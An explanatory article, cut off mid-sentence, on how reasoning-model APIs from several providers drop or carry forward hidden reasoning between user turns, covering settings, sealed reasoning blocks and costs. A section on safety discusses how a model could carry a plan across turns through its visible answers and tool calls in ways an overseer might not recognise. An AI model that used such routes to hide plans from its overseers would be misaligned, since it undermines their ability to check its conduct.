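# Dropping or keeping a language model's earlier reasoning in multi-turn APIs

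## How a conversation reaches a reasoning model, and where the hidden reasoning sits

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working for itself before it answers. It restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons the ones that fail. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the GPT and Claude models, sell access to such models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's program send text to a model and get text back. The developer receives the full answer, but either a shortened account of the working, called the reasoning summary, or nothing readable of it at all. Hidden reasoning is the text a reasoning model writes for itself before a tool call or an answer, and which the provider withholds from the user in whole or in part.

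When the conversation continues, the provider has to decide whether to show the model only its earlier answers or also the reasoning that led to them. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, as the first Opus model that keeps the earlier reasoning by default. OpenAI made the same change with GPT-5.6 in mid-2026. The effect of this choice depends on technical details that people who use these systems only through a chat window never see.

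### A model without memory

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so each response depends on the text supplied in that request. OpenAI calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, software sends the earlier messages to the model again every time the user writes a new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives an example in which the developer writes the model's earlier reply by hand and sends it as part of the history, and the request works just the same.

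The conversation history can reach the model in two ways. In a stateless request, the default in Anthropic's API, the provider stores none of the conversation, so the developer's program keeps it and sends all of it each time. Alternatively, the provider stores the messages and rebuilds the history, so the developer sends only the new message and an identifier for the earlier ones. OpenAI offers this second option and keeps stored responses for 30 days by default (November 2026). Anthropic has a trial version of it, in which a stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

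In the second route, the model still reads everything afresh each turn, even though it appears to remember. OpenAI bills for this rereading, so a developer who sends only an identifier still pays for all the earlier input tokens (words or fragments of words) in the chain.

All of this text has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens that one request can use for input, reasoning and answer combined. Anthropic has compared the window to working memory. Two techniques keep long conversations affordable, and both come up often in arguments about hidden reasoning.

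Prompt caching relies on consecutive requests being nearly identical. The prefix at a given point in a request is everything before that point, which can include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools, and the earlier messages. As long as the prefix stays unchanged, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of it, which lowers the price and reduces the delay. Caching doesn't change what the model reads.

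Compaction changes what the model reads by replacing older parts of a long conversation with a summary. In the simple form that Anthropic recommended for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the developer's program condenses the whole session into one message and starts the next request with that message and the new instruction. This removes all earlier hidden reasoning, even if the provider keeps it by default.

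### One user turn, several requests

The word "turn" causes much of the confusion in this area. In a plain chat, the user writes, the model answers, and each exchange is one request. When the model uses tools, one exchange can take several requests. A tool is a function the developer offers to the model, such as a calculator or a database search. The model usually cannot run the tool itself, so it writes a tool call, which names the tool and its inputs, and stops. The developer's program runs the tool and sends the result back in a new request.

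Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* follows one such case. A user asks for the revenue on 150 units at $50 each, and how it compares with the monthly average. The model reasons and calls a calculator. A second request brings back the result, 7,500, and the model reasons again and queries a database. A third request brings back the average, 5,200. The model reasons once more and answers that $7,500 is 44% above the average. The user asked one question and got one answer, and in between lay three requests and three pieces of hidden reasoning. (Some models, Claude Haiku 4.5 among them, reason only before the first call.)

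A user turn is everything from one user message to the model's final answer, including all the tool calls in between. A tool round is one tool call and its result, so the revenue question is one user turn with two tool rounds.

The providers' documents use the word "turn" inconsistently. Anthropic calls its simplest example, one question about the weather in Paris with one tool call, a "two-turn" round trip, but describes a tool-use loop as one assistant turn on the same page. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a 2025 tutorial for o3 and o4-mini, tells developers to add the model's output to the context "for the next turn", then explains a few lines later that the next API call belongs to the same turn. Message labels don't resolve the ambiguity either, because Anthropic's API puts tool results in messages labeled as coming from the user, although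 no user wrote them.

The ambiguity of "turn" matters most in claims about what happens to the reasoning. Coffey and Mital (2025), in *Why we built the Responses API*, told developers that OpenAI's newer interface preserves GPT-5's reasoning "across those turns", whereas the older one, Chat Completions, drops it between calls. OpenAI states that models released before GPT-5.6 use only the current turn's reasoning unless the developer can and does choose otherwise. By default, then, GPT-5 could not read the reasoning behind its earlier answers, though someone who takes "turn" to mean a user turn will conclude that it could. Coffey and Mital are almost certainly describing reasoning that is kept from one tool round to the next. If so, the benchmark gain they report from preserved reasoning is evidence about keeping reasoning within a user turn, and little evidence about carrying it from one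 user turn to another.

There is little dispute about keeping the reasoning within a user turn. A model that has called a tool is still partway through its response, and Anthropic requires developers to return the reasoning with the tool result. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* strongly recommended passing back every reasoning item since the last user message. The disagreement is about whether to keep earlier reasoning once the user writes again.

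### Stored, sent back, read

Saying that an API "preserves" reasoning can mean that someone keeps a copy that a later request can use, that the copy goes back to the provider with the next request, or that the provider includes it in the text the model reads. Only the last affects the model's input.

OpenAI's 2025 tutorial makes it easy to confuse the reasoning the API stores with the reasoning the model reads. It says that a developer who supplies the previous response's identifier gives the model automatic access to all earlier reasoning items. Its later discussion of caching, however, says that the API ignores and removes the first turn's reasoning in the second turn. The first statement fits what OpenAI stored, but the second covers what o3 and o4-mini read, so it is the relevant one when the user sends a new message. OpenAI added that sending the old items back does no harm, since the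 API discards any that are irrelevant to the current turn.

As of November 2026 the combinations include the following, each with the model's default setting.

| Arrangement | Who keeps the reasoning | What the developer sends | Does the model read it after a new user message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, history stored at OpenAI | OpenAI | An identifier | No |
| GPT-5.6, history stored at OpenAI | OpenAI | An identifier | Yes |
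| GPT-5.6, stateless requests | The developer, in encrypted form | The encrypted reasoning | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, stateless requests | The developer, in encrypted form | The encrypted reasoning | No, the API strips it |
| Claude Opus 5.5, stateless requests | The developer, in encrypted form | The encrypted reasoning | Yes |

The developers of the Haiku and Opus applications can run identical code that sends back everything they received, but only one of the two models reads the earlier reasoning. The reasoning is encrypted in a sealed reasoning block, so the developers can return it without seeing the text.

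Anthropic's newer models return reasoning blocks with an empty text field by default, but the full text is encrypted in a neighbouring field. The provider decrypts it when the block comes back, so the reasoning can be carried forward even though the developer cannot read it. Any summary is written by a different model for human readers, and the reasoning model still receives the original text.

Because these steps are separate, earlier reasoning can be dropped from a request without being deleted. In sample code for GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI sets the first request to use only the current turn's reasoning and the second to use the reasoning of all turns. The reasoning from the first request is still available, so the model can read it in the second. But if the developer's program discarded the reasoning and OpenAI stored none of it, asking for all turns doesn't bring it back. In the response, OpenAI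 reports which of the two modes was used and can list the items it removed, with "turn_boundary" as the reason for those from an earlier turn.

Anyone may download an open-weight model's files and run the model without going through a provider. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* instructs whoever runs a gpt-oss model to drop the earlier reasoning once a final answer has followed it.

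### The same conversation under both rules

In an invented but typical exchange, a user sends a 200-token message. The model writes 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 50-token tool call, and the tool returns 500 tokens. The model then reasons for another 1,000 tokens and gives a 300-token answer. The user replies with a 100-token follow-up.

Reasoning on this scale is normal. OpenAI says its models usually generate between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Even when asked for a joke in the 2025 tutorial, o4-mini used 128 of its 148 output tokens for reasoning.

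The first request contains only the user's 200-token message. The second, which returns the tool result, contains 3,750 tokens: the user's message, the first reasoning, the tool call and the result. The two designs are identical up to this point because the user turn is still in progress. They first differ at the third request, which delivers the follow-up.

| Item, in the order the model reads it | Reasoning dropped | Reasoning carried forward |
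|---|---|---|
| First user message | 200 | 200 |
| First hidden reasoning | – | 3,000 |
| Tool call | 50 | 50 |
| Tool result | 500 | 500 |
| Second hidden reasoning | – | 1,000 |
| Answer | 300 | 300 |
| Follow-up message | 100 | 100 |
| **Total tokens read** | **1,150** | **5,150** |

The left-hand column shows the visible record, meaning the user messages, model answers, tool calls and tool results that remain when the provider removes the hidden reasoning. This record is visible to the developer, but many applications show the user only the answers. In that column, a tool call directly follows the user's question, with no explanation of why the model chose that tool or what it expected to find. Some of Anthropic's models strip earlier reasoning, and Anthropic says they process such a conversation as if the reasoning had never been there.

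The right-hand input is about four and a half times as long, but that ratio depends on what else the request contains. A system prompt and tool list of 2,000 tokens would bring the totals to 3,150 and 7,150 tokens. The gap would still be 4,000 tokens, but it grows with every further user turn. After ten turns like this one, the input would contain 40,000 tokens of old reasoning if the API keeps it and none if the API drops it, unless the conversation was compacted along the way.

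The totals count what the model reads, which can differ from what the developer sends. A developer could send all seven items in both cases, and the provider would drop two of them to produce the left-hand column.

Dropping means leaving the hidden reasoning from earlier user turns out of what the model reads in the current turn, and carrying forward means letting the model read it. Four points are in dispute. The first is whether dropping removes the influence of the old reasoning at all, since the answers and tool calls it produced stay in the record. The second is how each design affects the quality and cost of the model's work. The last two concern people other than the developer who pays the bill. They are how each design affects oversight and auditing by those who have to check a model's conduct, and how it affects security and privacy once a provider, or a developer holding sealed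 blocks, keeps the reasoning for later use.

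## The case for dropping earlier reasoning

Dropping earlier reasoning was the default at both companies until late 2025, and the case for it is mostly practical. Old reasoning takes up space in the context window and goes out of date, and OpenAI said it had trained its models to do best without it in ordinary conversation.

### The rule, one request at a time

If a conversation has two user messages and each leads GPT-5.5 to call one tool, the conversation takes four requests on the model's default setting, which OpenAI calls "current_turn".

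| Request | What arrives | Hidden reasoning the model reads | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First user message | None | Reasoning A and a tool call |
| 2 | Tool result | A | Reasoning B and an answer |
| 3 | Second user message | None | Reasoning C and a tool call |
| 4 | Tool result | C | Reasoning D and an answer |

Reasoning A and B leave the model's input at request 3, when the second user message arrives. They don't return at request 4, even though that request is a tool round and its input again includes some of the model's own reasoning. The visible record stays in the input throughout.

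Earlier Claude models followed the same rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, didn't reason again after a tool result, so B and D would not exist. It could still read A at request 2. Developers could leave out older reasoning blocks, but Anthropic suggested sending everything because the API would pick out the blocks the model needed and charge only for those.

Without the exception for tool rounds, the model would lose its record of why it made a tool call. Suppose a model is debugging a program and searches for an old settings file that may be causing the bug. The search finds nothing. If the model can still read its reasoning, it can rule out the file and move on to the next possible cause. Otherwise it has only the request to fix a bug and an empty search result, and has to guess what the search was for.

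Anthropic enforced the exception with a cryptographic signature on each reasoning block. The signature verified that Claude had written the block, and a developer who altered a block got an error. OpenAI had a further reason to keep the reasoning between the tool calls of a single turn, because it had trained o3 and o4-mini that way, according to its *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*.

One argument for dropping earlier reasoning is that the model no longer needs it after giving its final answer. The model wrote that answer for someone who had not seen the reasoning, so the answer should contain everything such a reader needs, and in the next user turn the model is in the same position as that reader. This argument is convincing when the user moves to a new subject, but less so when the user writes "go on", which also counts as a new user turn.

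### Space and stale reasoning

In the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, the stated purpose of stripping old reasoning is to save capacity "for actual conversation content". Anthropic gives the calculation as

tokens in the window = (input tokens − earlier reasoning tokens) + tokens of the current turn.

In the invented exchange of the previous section, this takes 4,000 tokens of old reasoning out of the count.

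Dropping earlier reasoning saves more space on harder tasks. For complex tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic suggested starting with a reasoning budget of 16,000 tokens or more. A model that used 16,000 tokens in each of ten user turns would write 160,000 tokens of reasoning, which is most of the standard 200,000-token window. Models don't always use the whole budget, so this is close to a worst case. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on, the API returned an error if the prompt and the permitted output together exceeded the window, instead of shortening the permitted output to fit as it had before. If the old reasoning had been left in, developers would have had to start cutting the conversation much sooner.

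In a Hacker News exchange with EnPissant around January 2026, jumploops, a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, described the free share of the context window jumping after each user turn, for example from 70% to 85%. The requests were missing the reasoning from past responses, but only across user turns. This is one person's account of one product, but 15% of the window is a lot to recover without deleting any messages.

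Saving space becomes a weaker argument for dropping earlier reasoning as context windows grow. By October 2025, Anthropic had a trial version of a million-token window for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and those 160,000 tokens would take up 16% of it.

Earlier reasoning can also be out of date, which a bigger context window doesn't fix. It includes guesses the model abandoned and assumptions the user may since have corrected. If a user asks for a budget for an event in July and then moves the event to December, thousands of tokens of earlier reasoning may be based on the wrong month. The earlier answer is based on the wrong month too, but it is much shorter.

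OpenAI told developers using o3 to start a new conversation for an unrelated topic, because irrelevant earlier context could lead to incomplete or "lazy" answers. It also recommended replacing long lists of old tool calls with a short summary. This advice is about visible messages and tool calls rather than reasoning, and OpenAI published no measurements with it. But if old tool calls can distract a model, old reasoning probably can too.

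One objection to dropping earlier reasoning is that some of it is still useful. A model that cannot read about an approach it abandoned may try it again. In the Hacker News discussion, jumploops conceded that dropping can lose context between two related user turns, and got around this by having the model write progress notes and plans to files. This is a decent solution for someone who favours dropping, because the notes are short and the user can read them too. But it depends on the model noting the right things before the next message arrives.

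### Models trained to do without it

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 tutorial for o3 and o4-mini that developers don't need to send back the reasoning that the API discards in a typical conversation, since the model is "trained to produce the best output without" it.

This would be a reason to drop the reasoning even if space were unlimited. If a model was trained on conversations where earlier answers appeared without their reasoning, a conversation with the reasoning left in is unfamiliar input, and the extra text could do more harm than good. However, OpenAI gave no measurements to support the claim in the tutorial, and the argument doesn't help a provider decide how to train its next model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 with reasoning that persists across turns, so for that model the same argument favours keeping it.

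OpenAI's rule for its gpt-oss models is to drop reasoning from earlier turns, even though the models return their reasoning in readable form to whoever runs them, partly so that researchers can study it. This suggests that OpenAI has a reason other than secrecy for dropping it. That would be harder to infer from a closed model, whose provider might drop the reasoning to keep it secret.

The models use a message format called harmony, which sorts their output into channels. Reasoning goes into "analysis", the answer into "final", and calls to a developer's own functions usually into "commentary". In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks for 2 + 2, and the model writes one line of analysis and then the answer. When the user then asks about 9 / 2, the new input contains the first question, its answer and the second question, but not the line of analysis. OpenAI specifies this layout "for the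 model to work properly", a claim about performance that fits the explanation from training.

Tool rounds are an exception here too. For example, when a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model reasons in one sentence that it needs the weather function, then calls it. That sentence goes back in the prompt with the tool result so that the model can continue its reasoning or give the answer.

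OpenAI's rule is to drop all analysis messages after a final answer, while function calls in the commentary channel can remain. The gpt-oss models normally call their built-in browser and Python tools from the analysis channel, so the rule, taken literally, removes those calls too. The next user turn would then start with an answer but no record of the search or calculation behind it.

Because the weights are open, whether the rule is followed depends on the software that runs the model. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, finds the most recent final answer and removes all analysis before it. Its developers wrote their own code for this because OpenAI's harmony library removes old reasoning only when the model's last message is a final answer. They say the library fails in longer conversations when a request includes reasoning from several earlier turns. Request 4 in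 the table above looks like such a case, because the model's last message there is a tool call. An operator who relies on the library alone may therefore be keeping old reasoning unintentionally.

### What developers were told

The rule is simple, but developers had trouble finding out what it was, partly because of the contradiction in OpenAI's 2025 tutorial. On OpenAI's developer forum, a reader in the thread *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)* was unsure when reasoning could be reused.

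Another developer, in *Responses API Context Management*, quoted two of OpenAI's pages. According to one, developers "can discard older reasoning items" unless they are responding to a function call. According to the other, reasoning from an older turn never reaches the model, even if the developer sends it. The developer asked whether it was safe to send everything, and whether the token savings would then be automatic. Both passages can be true, since the first covers what a developer may leave out and the second covers what the API does with whatever is sent. But the first suggests that the developer's choice affects what the model reads, and in ordinary conversation with those models it didn't.

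OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 was no clearer in June 2026. OpenAI described reasoning tokens as discarded from step to step, yet told developers with stateless requests that they "must still retain reasoning items across conversation turns". "Turns" probably means tool rounds there. If it doesn't, developers were being told to store and resend text that the API would discard. According to the same guide, OpenAI's systems "smartly" ignore any reasoning that is irrelevant to the developer's functions. That sounds like a case-by-case judgement, whereas the tutorial describes a fixed cut-off at the user's next message.

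In the Hacker News exchange, EnPissant first doubted that Codex lost any reasoning, since it sends the encrypted blocks back with every request. jumploops pointed to the tutorial, and EnPissant accepted that it described reasoning being removed between user messages. EnPissant then found the opposite in the post by Coffey and Mital of OpenAI, and the two commenters concluded that OpenAI was probably using "turn" in two senses.

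jumploops also reported that someone from OpenAI had called the removal expected, and a limitation of the Responses API. This is second-hand, but it fits poorly with the tutorial. If OpenAI had trained its models to do best without earlier reasoning, removing it was a benefit, and there was no limitation to apologise for. OpenAI changed the default a few months later.

The API reference for the new setting did not list which models accept "all_turns", the option that carries reasoning forward, so a developer tested it and posted the results in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*. GPT-5.4 accepted the option, but GPT-5.2 returned an error and allowed only "auto" and "current_turn". GPT-5.4 therefore dropped earlier reasoning by default, while GPT-5.2 always dropped it. In November 2026, OpenAI still named only the GPT-5.6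 models and GPT-6.1 Sol as supporting "all_turns".

### Dropping as a setting

GPT-5.6 carries reasoning forward by default, but developers can still choose the old behaviour of dropping it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends "current_turn" when earlier reasoning is no longer relevant, and "all_turns" when a task's goals, assumptions and priorities stay stable. For example, "current_turn" would suit a customer-service chat that moves from a refund to an unrelated order, while "all_turns" would suit a long effort to fix one program.

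OpenAI also recommends "current_turn" for programs that resend a long history containing items the model no longer needs.

With the setting, developers have to make a decision that the provider used to make, and they can't read the reasoning first. Their code can detect that the user has changed the subject, but not whether the encrypted text contains a mistaken assumption or a warning that still matters. With a fixed rule, developers at least don't have to guess, which may be the best argument for making dropping the default and not just an option.

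### Whether dropping is also safer

OpenAI's current guide presents "current_turn" as a way to reduce the input and gives no safety reason, but one can make a safety argument for it. If the model reads only the visible record of earlier turns, an overseer with that record can read everything the model now has from them. A plan formed in hidden reasoning could reach the next user turn only through an answer or a tool call, where the overseer might notice it.

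The gpt-oss documentation suggests a second reason. OpenAI has not trained these models' reasoning to the same safety standards as their answers, and warns that it may contain harmful content. The warning is about showing the reasoning to users, but if the reasoning is the least controlled text in a conversation, that is also some reason not to feed it back to the model at every turn.

Both arguments rely on the assumption that removing the earlier reasoning removes most of its effect. But a model can still follow a plan over several turns if it can reconstruct the plan from its earlier answers and tool calls, and an overseer reading those same answers may not recognise the plan.

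## The case for carrying earlier reasoning forward

The main argument for carrying earlier reasoning forward is that a model without it has to work out its plan again. The model may be able to reconstruct the plan from its answers and tool calls, but it may also reach a different result. This argument applies mostly to long tasks, where each message continues the work of the last.

In OpenAI's sample code for the feature, the user first asks the model to inspect a program's files and identify the likely bug, then asks it to patch the bug and explain the change. The first answer only has to name the bug. But to find it, the model may have checked several other functions, ruled out most of them, and noticed which parts of the program depend on the faulty one. Much of that matters for the patch.

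### What the answer leaves out

Rejected options are the easiest to lose when earlier reasoning is dropped, because an answer usually presents only the option the model chose. Working assumptions are often lost too, since the answer may not mention them. An answer may also include only part of a plan. For example, a model that has worked out six steps for moving a database may describe only the first, because the user asked only for that one.

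Earlier reasoning can contain details that help the model continue a task but that the user doesn't need. Supporters of dropping it say that a good answer contains everything its reader needs, but an answer that also included those details would be long and tiresome. Progress notes in a file avoid this problem only if the model correctly predicts which details later turns will require. Keeping the full reasoning makes that prediction unnecessary.

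Dropping reasoning at each new user message also makes what the model keeps depend on the application's design. Suppose a model is halfway through the database move and wants permission to delete an old table. If the application gives it a tool for asking the user, the reply comes back as a tool result and the model keeps all its reasoning. If the model asks in an ordinary message, the user's "yes" starts a new user turn, and the model loses the reasoning that led to the question. This seems to me the strongest argument against a fixed cut-off at the user's message, because the task hasn't changed.

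A warning from Anthropic is indirect evidence that models redo lost reasoning. Its API lets developers remove reasoning blocks that fail a check, but Anthropic warns that doing so can "significantly increase output tokens". Those tokens include reasoning, so the model is probably redoing some of what was removed. But Anthropic gave no figures, and it was trying to discourage developers from relying on the option.

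One worry is that old reasoning misleads the model, but Anthropic says that keeping it has "no negative effect on model performance". That is hard to believe for every conversation, including those where the user has corrected an early assumption. It is more plausible as an average, and for models trained to work with their earlier reasoning in context.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its open-weight model Kimi K3 with earlier reasoning left in the conversation, according to NVIDIA, which offers the model on its platform. Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for developers, tells customers who train their own versions to treat old reasoning the same way in use as in training. OpenAI's *Model guidance* from September 2026 gives two further reasons for GPT-5.6's new default: better quality over several turns and more efficient caching.

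### How a sealed reasoning block works

OpenAI and Anthropic carry reasoning forward without showing it to the developer. In a stateless request, the process is as follows.

1. The model writes its reasoning, then a tool call or an answer.
2. The provider encrypts the reasoning and returns it with the rest of the output. OpenAI puts the encrypted text in a field called "encrypted_content", and Anthropic puts it in one called "signature".
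3. The developer's program saves the block at its place in the conversation, unread.
4. When the user writes again, the program sends back the whole conversation, including the block, with the new message at the end.
5. The provider checks the block. Depending on the model, it may check who wrote the block, whether the current model may read it, and whether it belongs to this account and conversation.
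6. If the block passes, the provider decrypts it and inserts the original reasoning before the tool call or answer that it led to. The model then reads it along with everything else.

The developer cannot change the reasoning by editing the readable part of the block. When Anthropic returns a block with an empty text field, it ignores anything the developer later writes there. Anthropic also seals progress updates, the short notes that some Claude models write between tool calls for the person watching. The developer sees at most a summary of each note, but the model gets the full text back.

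Anthropic redacts some reasoning for safety. The blocks that contain it have no readable field and are labeled "redacted_thinking" instead of "thinking". A program that saves only "thinking" blocks will lose the redacted ones, and its developer may never notice.

### Why the block goes through the developer

The provider sends the developer a block of reasoning that the developer can't read but must hold and send back with the next request. This is necessary because the provider keeps no copy of a stateless request.

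Some organisations can only use OpenAI's API statelessly because they have Zero Data Retention, an arrangement for customers who don't want OpenAI to keep the contents of their requests. In 2025, OpenAI presented encrypted reasoning as useful for "those who can't use the API in a stateful way". Developers originally had to ask for it, but by November 2026 OpenAI returned it by default with every stateless response.

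The encryption protects the provider's interests more than the developer's. Both companies want to keep the raw reasoning private, partly so that competitors can't train models on it.

In the stored alternative, the developer sends only "previous_response_id", a reference to the previous response. The developer's program can't lose a block or put it in the wrong place, because it never handles one. In exchange, OpenAI keeps a copy of the conversation. OpenAI also offers a conversation object whose contents don't expire after the usual 30 days, so a task can continue across sessions and devices.

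### Settings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's "reasoning.context" setting switches between "current_turn" and "all_turns". A third value, "auto", applies the model's default, as does omitting the setting. OpenAI doesn't state the default for GPT-6.1 Sol, so developers using that model should set the value themselves or check the value returned in the response.

If a program saves only the user's messages and the model's answers, "all_turns" has no earlier reasoning to carry forward. It is easy to leave the reasoning out by mistake because the conversation still looks complete without it.

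Whether Anthropic's API keeps earlier reasoning by default depends on the model. According to the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, keeping it became the default with Claude Opus 4.5 and "models numbered 4.6 and higher". The small Haiku models changed last, with Haiku 5.5.

Developers can override the default with the "clear_thinking_20251015" option, either to clear old reasoning from a long session on Opus 5.5 or to keep it on a model that would normally strip it. Outside tool use, they can also leave old blocks out of the request, but Anthropic doesn't allow gaps, so a developer with three blocks can't omit only the second.

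Google's equivalent of the sealed block is the thought signature. The August 2026 version of *Thought signatures* describes signatures as encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process. That description leaves open whether they contain the full text. Google distinguishes a turn, the complete exchange between user and model, from a step within it.

In Google's example, a user asks Gemini 3 to check flight AA100 and book a taxi if the flight is delayed. The model calls the flight tool and returns a signature with the call. The flight is delayed, so the model calls the taxi tool and returns another signature. The developer has to include both signatures when sending the taxi confirmation, or the API rejects the request. If the model makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature.

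The API finds the user's most recent ordinary message and checks for signatures only in the function calls after it, so it doesn't require signatures from earlier user turns. Google still recommends returning the signatures that come with ordinary answers, because performance may suffer without them.

Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* is firmer. It tells developers to return signatures from previous responses so that the model keeps "full context across multiple turns". This suggests that Gemini 3 can use reasoning from earlier user turns, because otherwise omitting the signatures would do no harm. But this instruction is weaker evidence than OpenAI's and Anthropic's explicit statements about what their models read.

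Google also accepts two dummy signatures, for developers who move a conversation from another model or insert a function call themselves. One of them, "skip_thought_signature_validator", lets the request pass validation but gives the model no reasoning.

### Services that return readable reasoning

Several services for open-weight models return the reasoning as plain text, usually in a field called "reasoning_content", and expect the developer to send it back. The developer can read this text before the next request, which isn't possible with a sealed block, but can't always leave it out.

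DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, in its August 2026 version, sets a rule for DeepSeek V4 that lies between the two designs. If the model answered a user message without calling a tool, the API ignores the reasoning behind that answer in later turns. If the model called a tool, the developer has to send the reasoning back in every later request, including those after new user messages, or the API returns an error. This makes some sense, because a conversational answer can often be understood without the reasoning behind it, but it is hard to tell from a list of tool calls why the model made them.

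DeepSeek illustrates the rule with a user who asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou and then in Guangzhou. The model looks up the date and then the weather for the first question, but only the weather for the second, because it already has the date. The date is also in the earlier tool result, which stays in the visible record whether or not the reasoning is kept, so the skipped lookup doesn't prove that the old reasoning helped.

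DeepSeek's documentation is less clear about requests that offer tools the model doesn't use. In one place it says the earlier reasoning must be sent back only if the model called a tool, and in another it says this is required for any request that includes a list of tools. Sending all the earlier reasoning is safe because the API ignores what it doesn't need.

Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products*, an undated notice, sets a similar rule for the company's MiMo models. When a conversation includes tool calls, the API returns an error if the reasoning that accompanied them is missing. Xiaomi says the model would otherwise have an incomplete context.

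Moonshot AI has moved furthest towards carrying all earlier reasoning forward. Kimi K2.6 drops earlier reasoning by default, but developers can keep it by setting "thinking.keep" to "all". On K2.7-code, according to the company, developers can no longer choose to drop it. Moonshot AI also always keeps reasoning for K3 and K3.1 Pro, and tells developers to return each of the model's messages complete, whether or not the model called a tool.

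The hosting service SiliconFlow requires developers using Z.AI's GLM-4.7 to return the model's reasoning unchanged throughout a sequence of tool calls. Fireworks AI uses the same model to demonstrate carrying reasoning over from one user turn to the next.

Fireworks' "reasoning_history" setting lets developers carry all earlier reasoning forward ("preserved") or keep it only within the current user turn ("interleaved"). For Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and 3.8, "disabled" removes even the reasoning between tool calls. If the developer doesn't choose a value, Fireworks follows the model's own template, the file that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. When the template preserves reasoning but an earlier answer has none, the template inserts an empty reasoning block before that answer.

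The table gives the rules at these services in the second half of 2026.

| Models | Reasoning from earlier user turns | How the developer can change this | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models before GPT-5.6 | Dropped by default | "all_turns", where the model supports it | November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Carried forward by default | "current_turn" | November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Sol | Can be carried forward, default not stated | "reasoning.context" | November 2026 |
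| Anthropic: Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Carried forward by default | "clear_thinking_20251015" | November 2026 |
| Anthropic: earlier Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 | Dropped by default | "clear_thinking_20251015" | November 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 3 | Google recommends returning it but doesn't enforce this | Leave out old signatures | August 2026 |
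| DeepSeek: V4 | Carried forward after tool calls, otherwise dropped | No choice after a tool call | August 2026 |
| Moonshot AI: Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Always carried forward | Not possible | Late 2026 |
| Moonshot AI: Kimi K2.6 | Dropped by default | "thinking.keep" | Late 2026 |
| Fireworks AI: Qwen 3.6 and 3.8 | Depends on the model's template | "reasoning_history" | December 2026 |

### When the reasoning doesn't arrive

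Even a model that carries reasoning forward by default may not receive the earlier reasoning. The most common causes are probably switching models, editing the conversation, and compacting it.

OpenAI allows reasoning to pass only between models of the same family, so a conversation that moves from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 loses its earlier reasoning. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna can reuse each other's reasoning, but also that the API removes reasoning when a conversation moves to a less capable model in the same family. These statements appear to conflict for a move from Sol, the flagship, to the cheaper Luna.

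Anthropic's rules also depend on the direction of the switch. On the Claude API, a conversation that moves from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 keeps its earlier reasoning, but one that moves the other way loses it. This is awkward for an application that uses an expensive model to make a plan and a cheaper one to carry it out, because the cheaper model can't read the reasoning behind the plan. Reasoning can also be lost when a safety filter stops one model and the application falls back on another. Anthropic drops the reasoning blocks that the new model can't read without returning an error, and doesn't charge for them.

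Editing earlier messages can also discard reasoning on newer models, which check that a reasoning block still belongs to the conversation that produced it. From GPT-6.2 on, a developer who shortens an old tool result to save space also loses the reasoning that came after it. Removing the whole result doesn't by itself trigger that check. On Claude models that make such a check, an edit can cause an error unless the developer has set the API to drop the affected blocks.

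Compaction is harder to avoid, because long tasks, which benefit most from earlier reasoning, are also the most likely to outgrow the context window. The model then has only a summary of the older work, which has the same weakness as progress notes. Anthropic has a trial version that reduces the loss by summarising only the older turns and keeping the most recent ones word for word.

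## Whether dropping the reasoning removes its influence

Dropping earlier reasoning doesn't remove the answer or tool calls it led to, or undo the model's changes to files. Old reasoning can therefore affect the next turn even if nobody sends it back.

The safety argument for dropping earlier reasoning and the complaint that dropping it makes the model lose its plan both hold only if little of the reasoning's influence survives. That depends on how much of the plan shows in what remains of the conversation, and this varies from none to nearly all of it.

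### The routes from old reasoning to new output

Call the hidden reasoning of the first user turn R, and the model's output in the next user turn Y. If the provider really drops R, it can affect Y by only two routes. One is the visible record. The other is the outside world, which includes files the model edited, messages it sent and notes it saved. Call the record and these changes together V. Then the order of causes is

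R → V → Y

The user's second message is part of the step from V to Y, because the user writes it after seeing the answer. R, V and Y also share earlier context, such as the system prompt and the user's first message.

The mutual information between the old reasoning R and the new output Y, written I(R;Y), measures how much someone could learn about the reasoning from the output. It is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the reasoning. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the reasoning and the output are unrelated, their mutual information is zero.

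For a chain like the one above, a standard result called the data-processing inequality applies. With the shared context held fixed,

I(R;Y) ≤ I(R;V).

The next output can't contain more information about the old reasoning than the record and the changed world do. The inequality gives only an upper limit, since the model may ignore most of V when it writes Y. It also doesn't measure how important the information is, since a single bit can record whether a model decided to delete the only backup.

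The inequality depends on several assumptions about how the system works:

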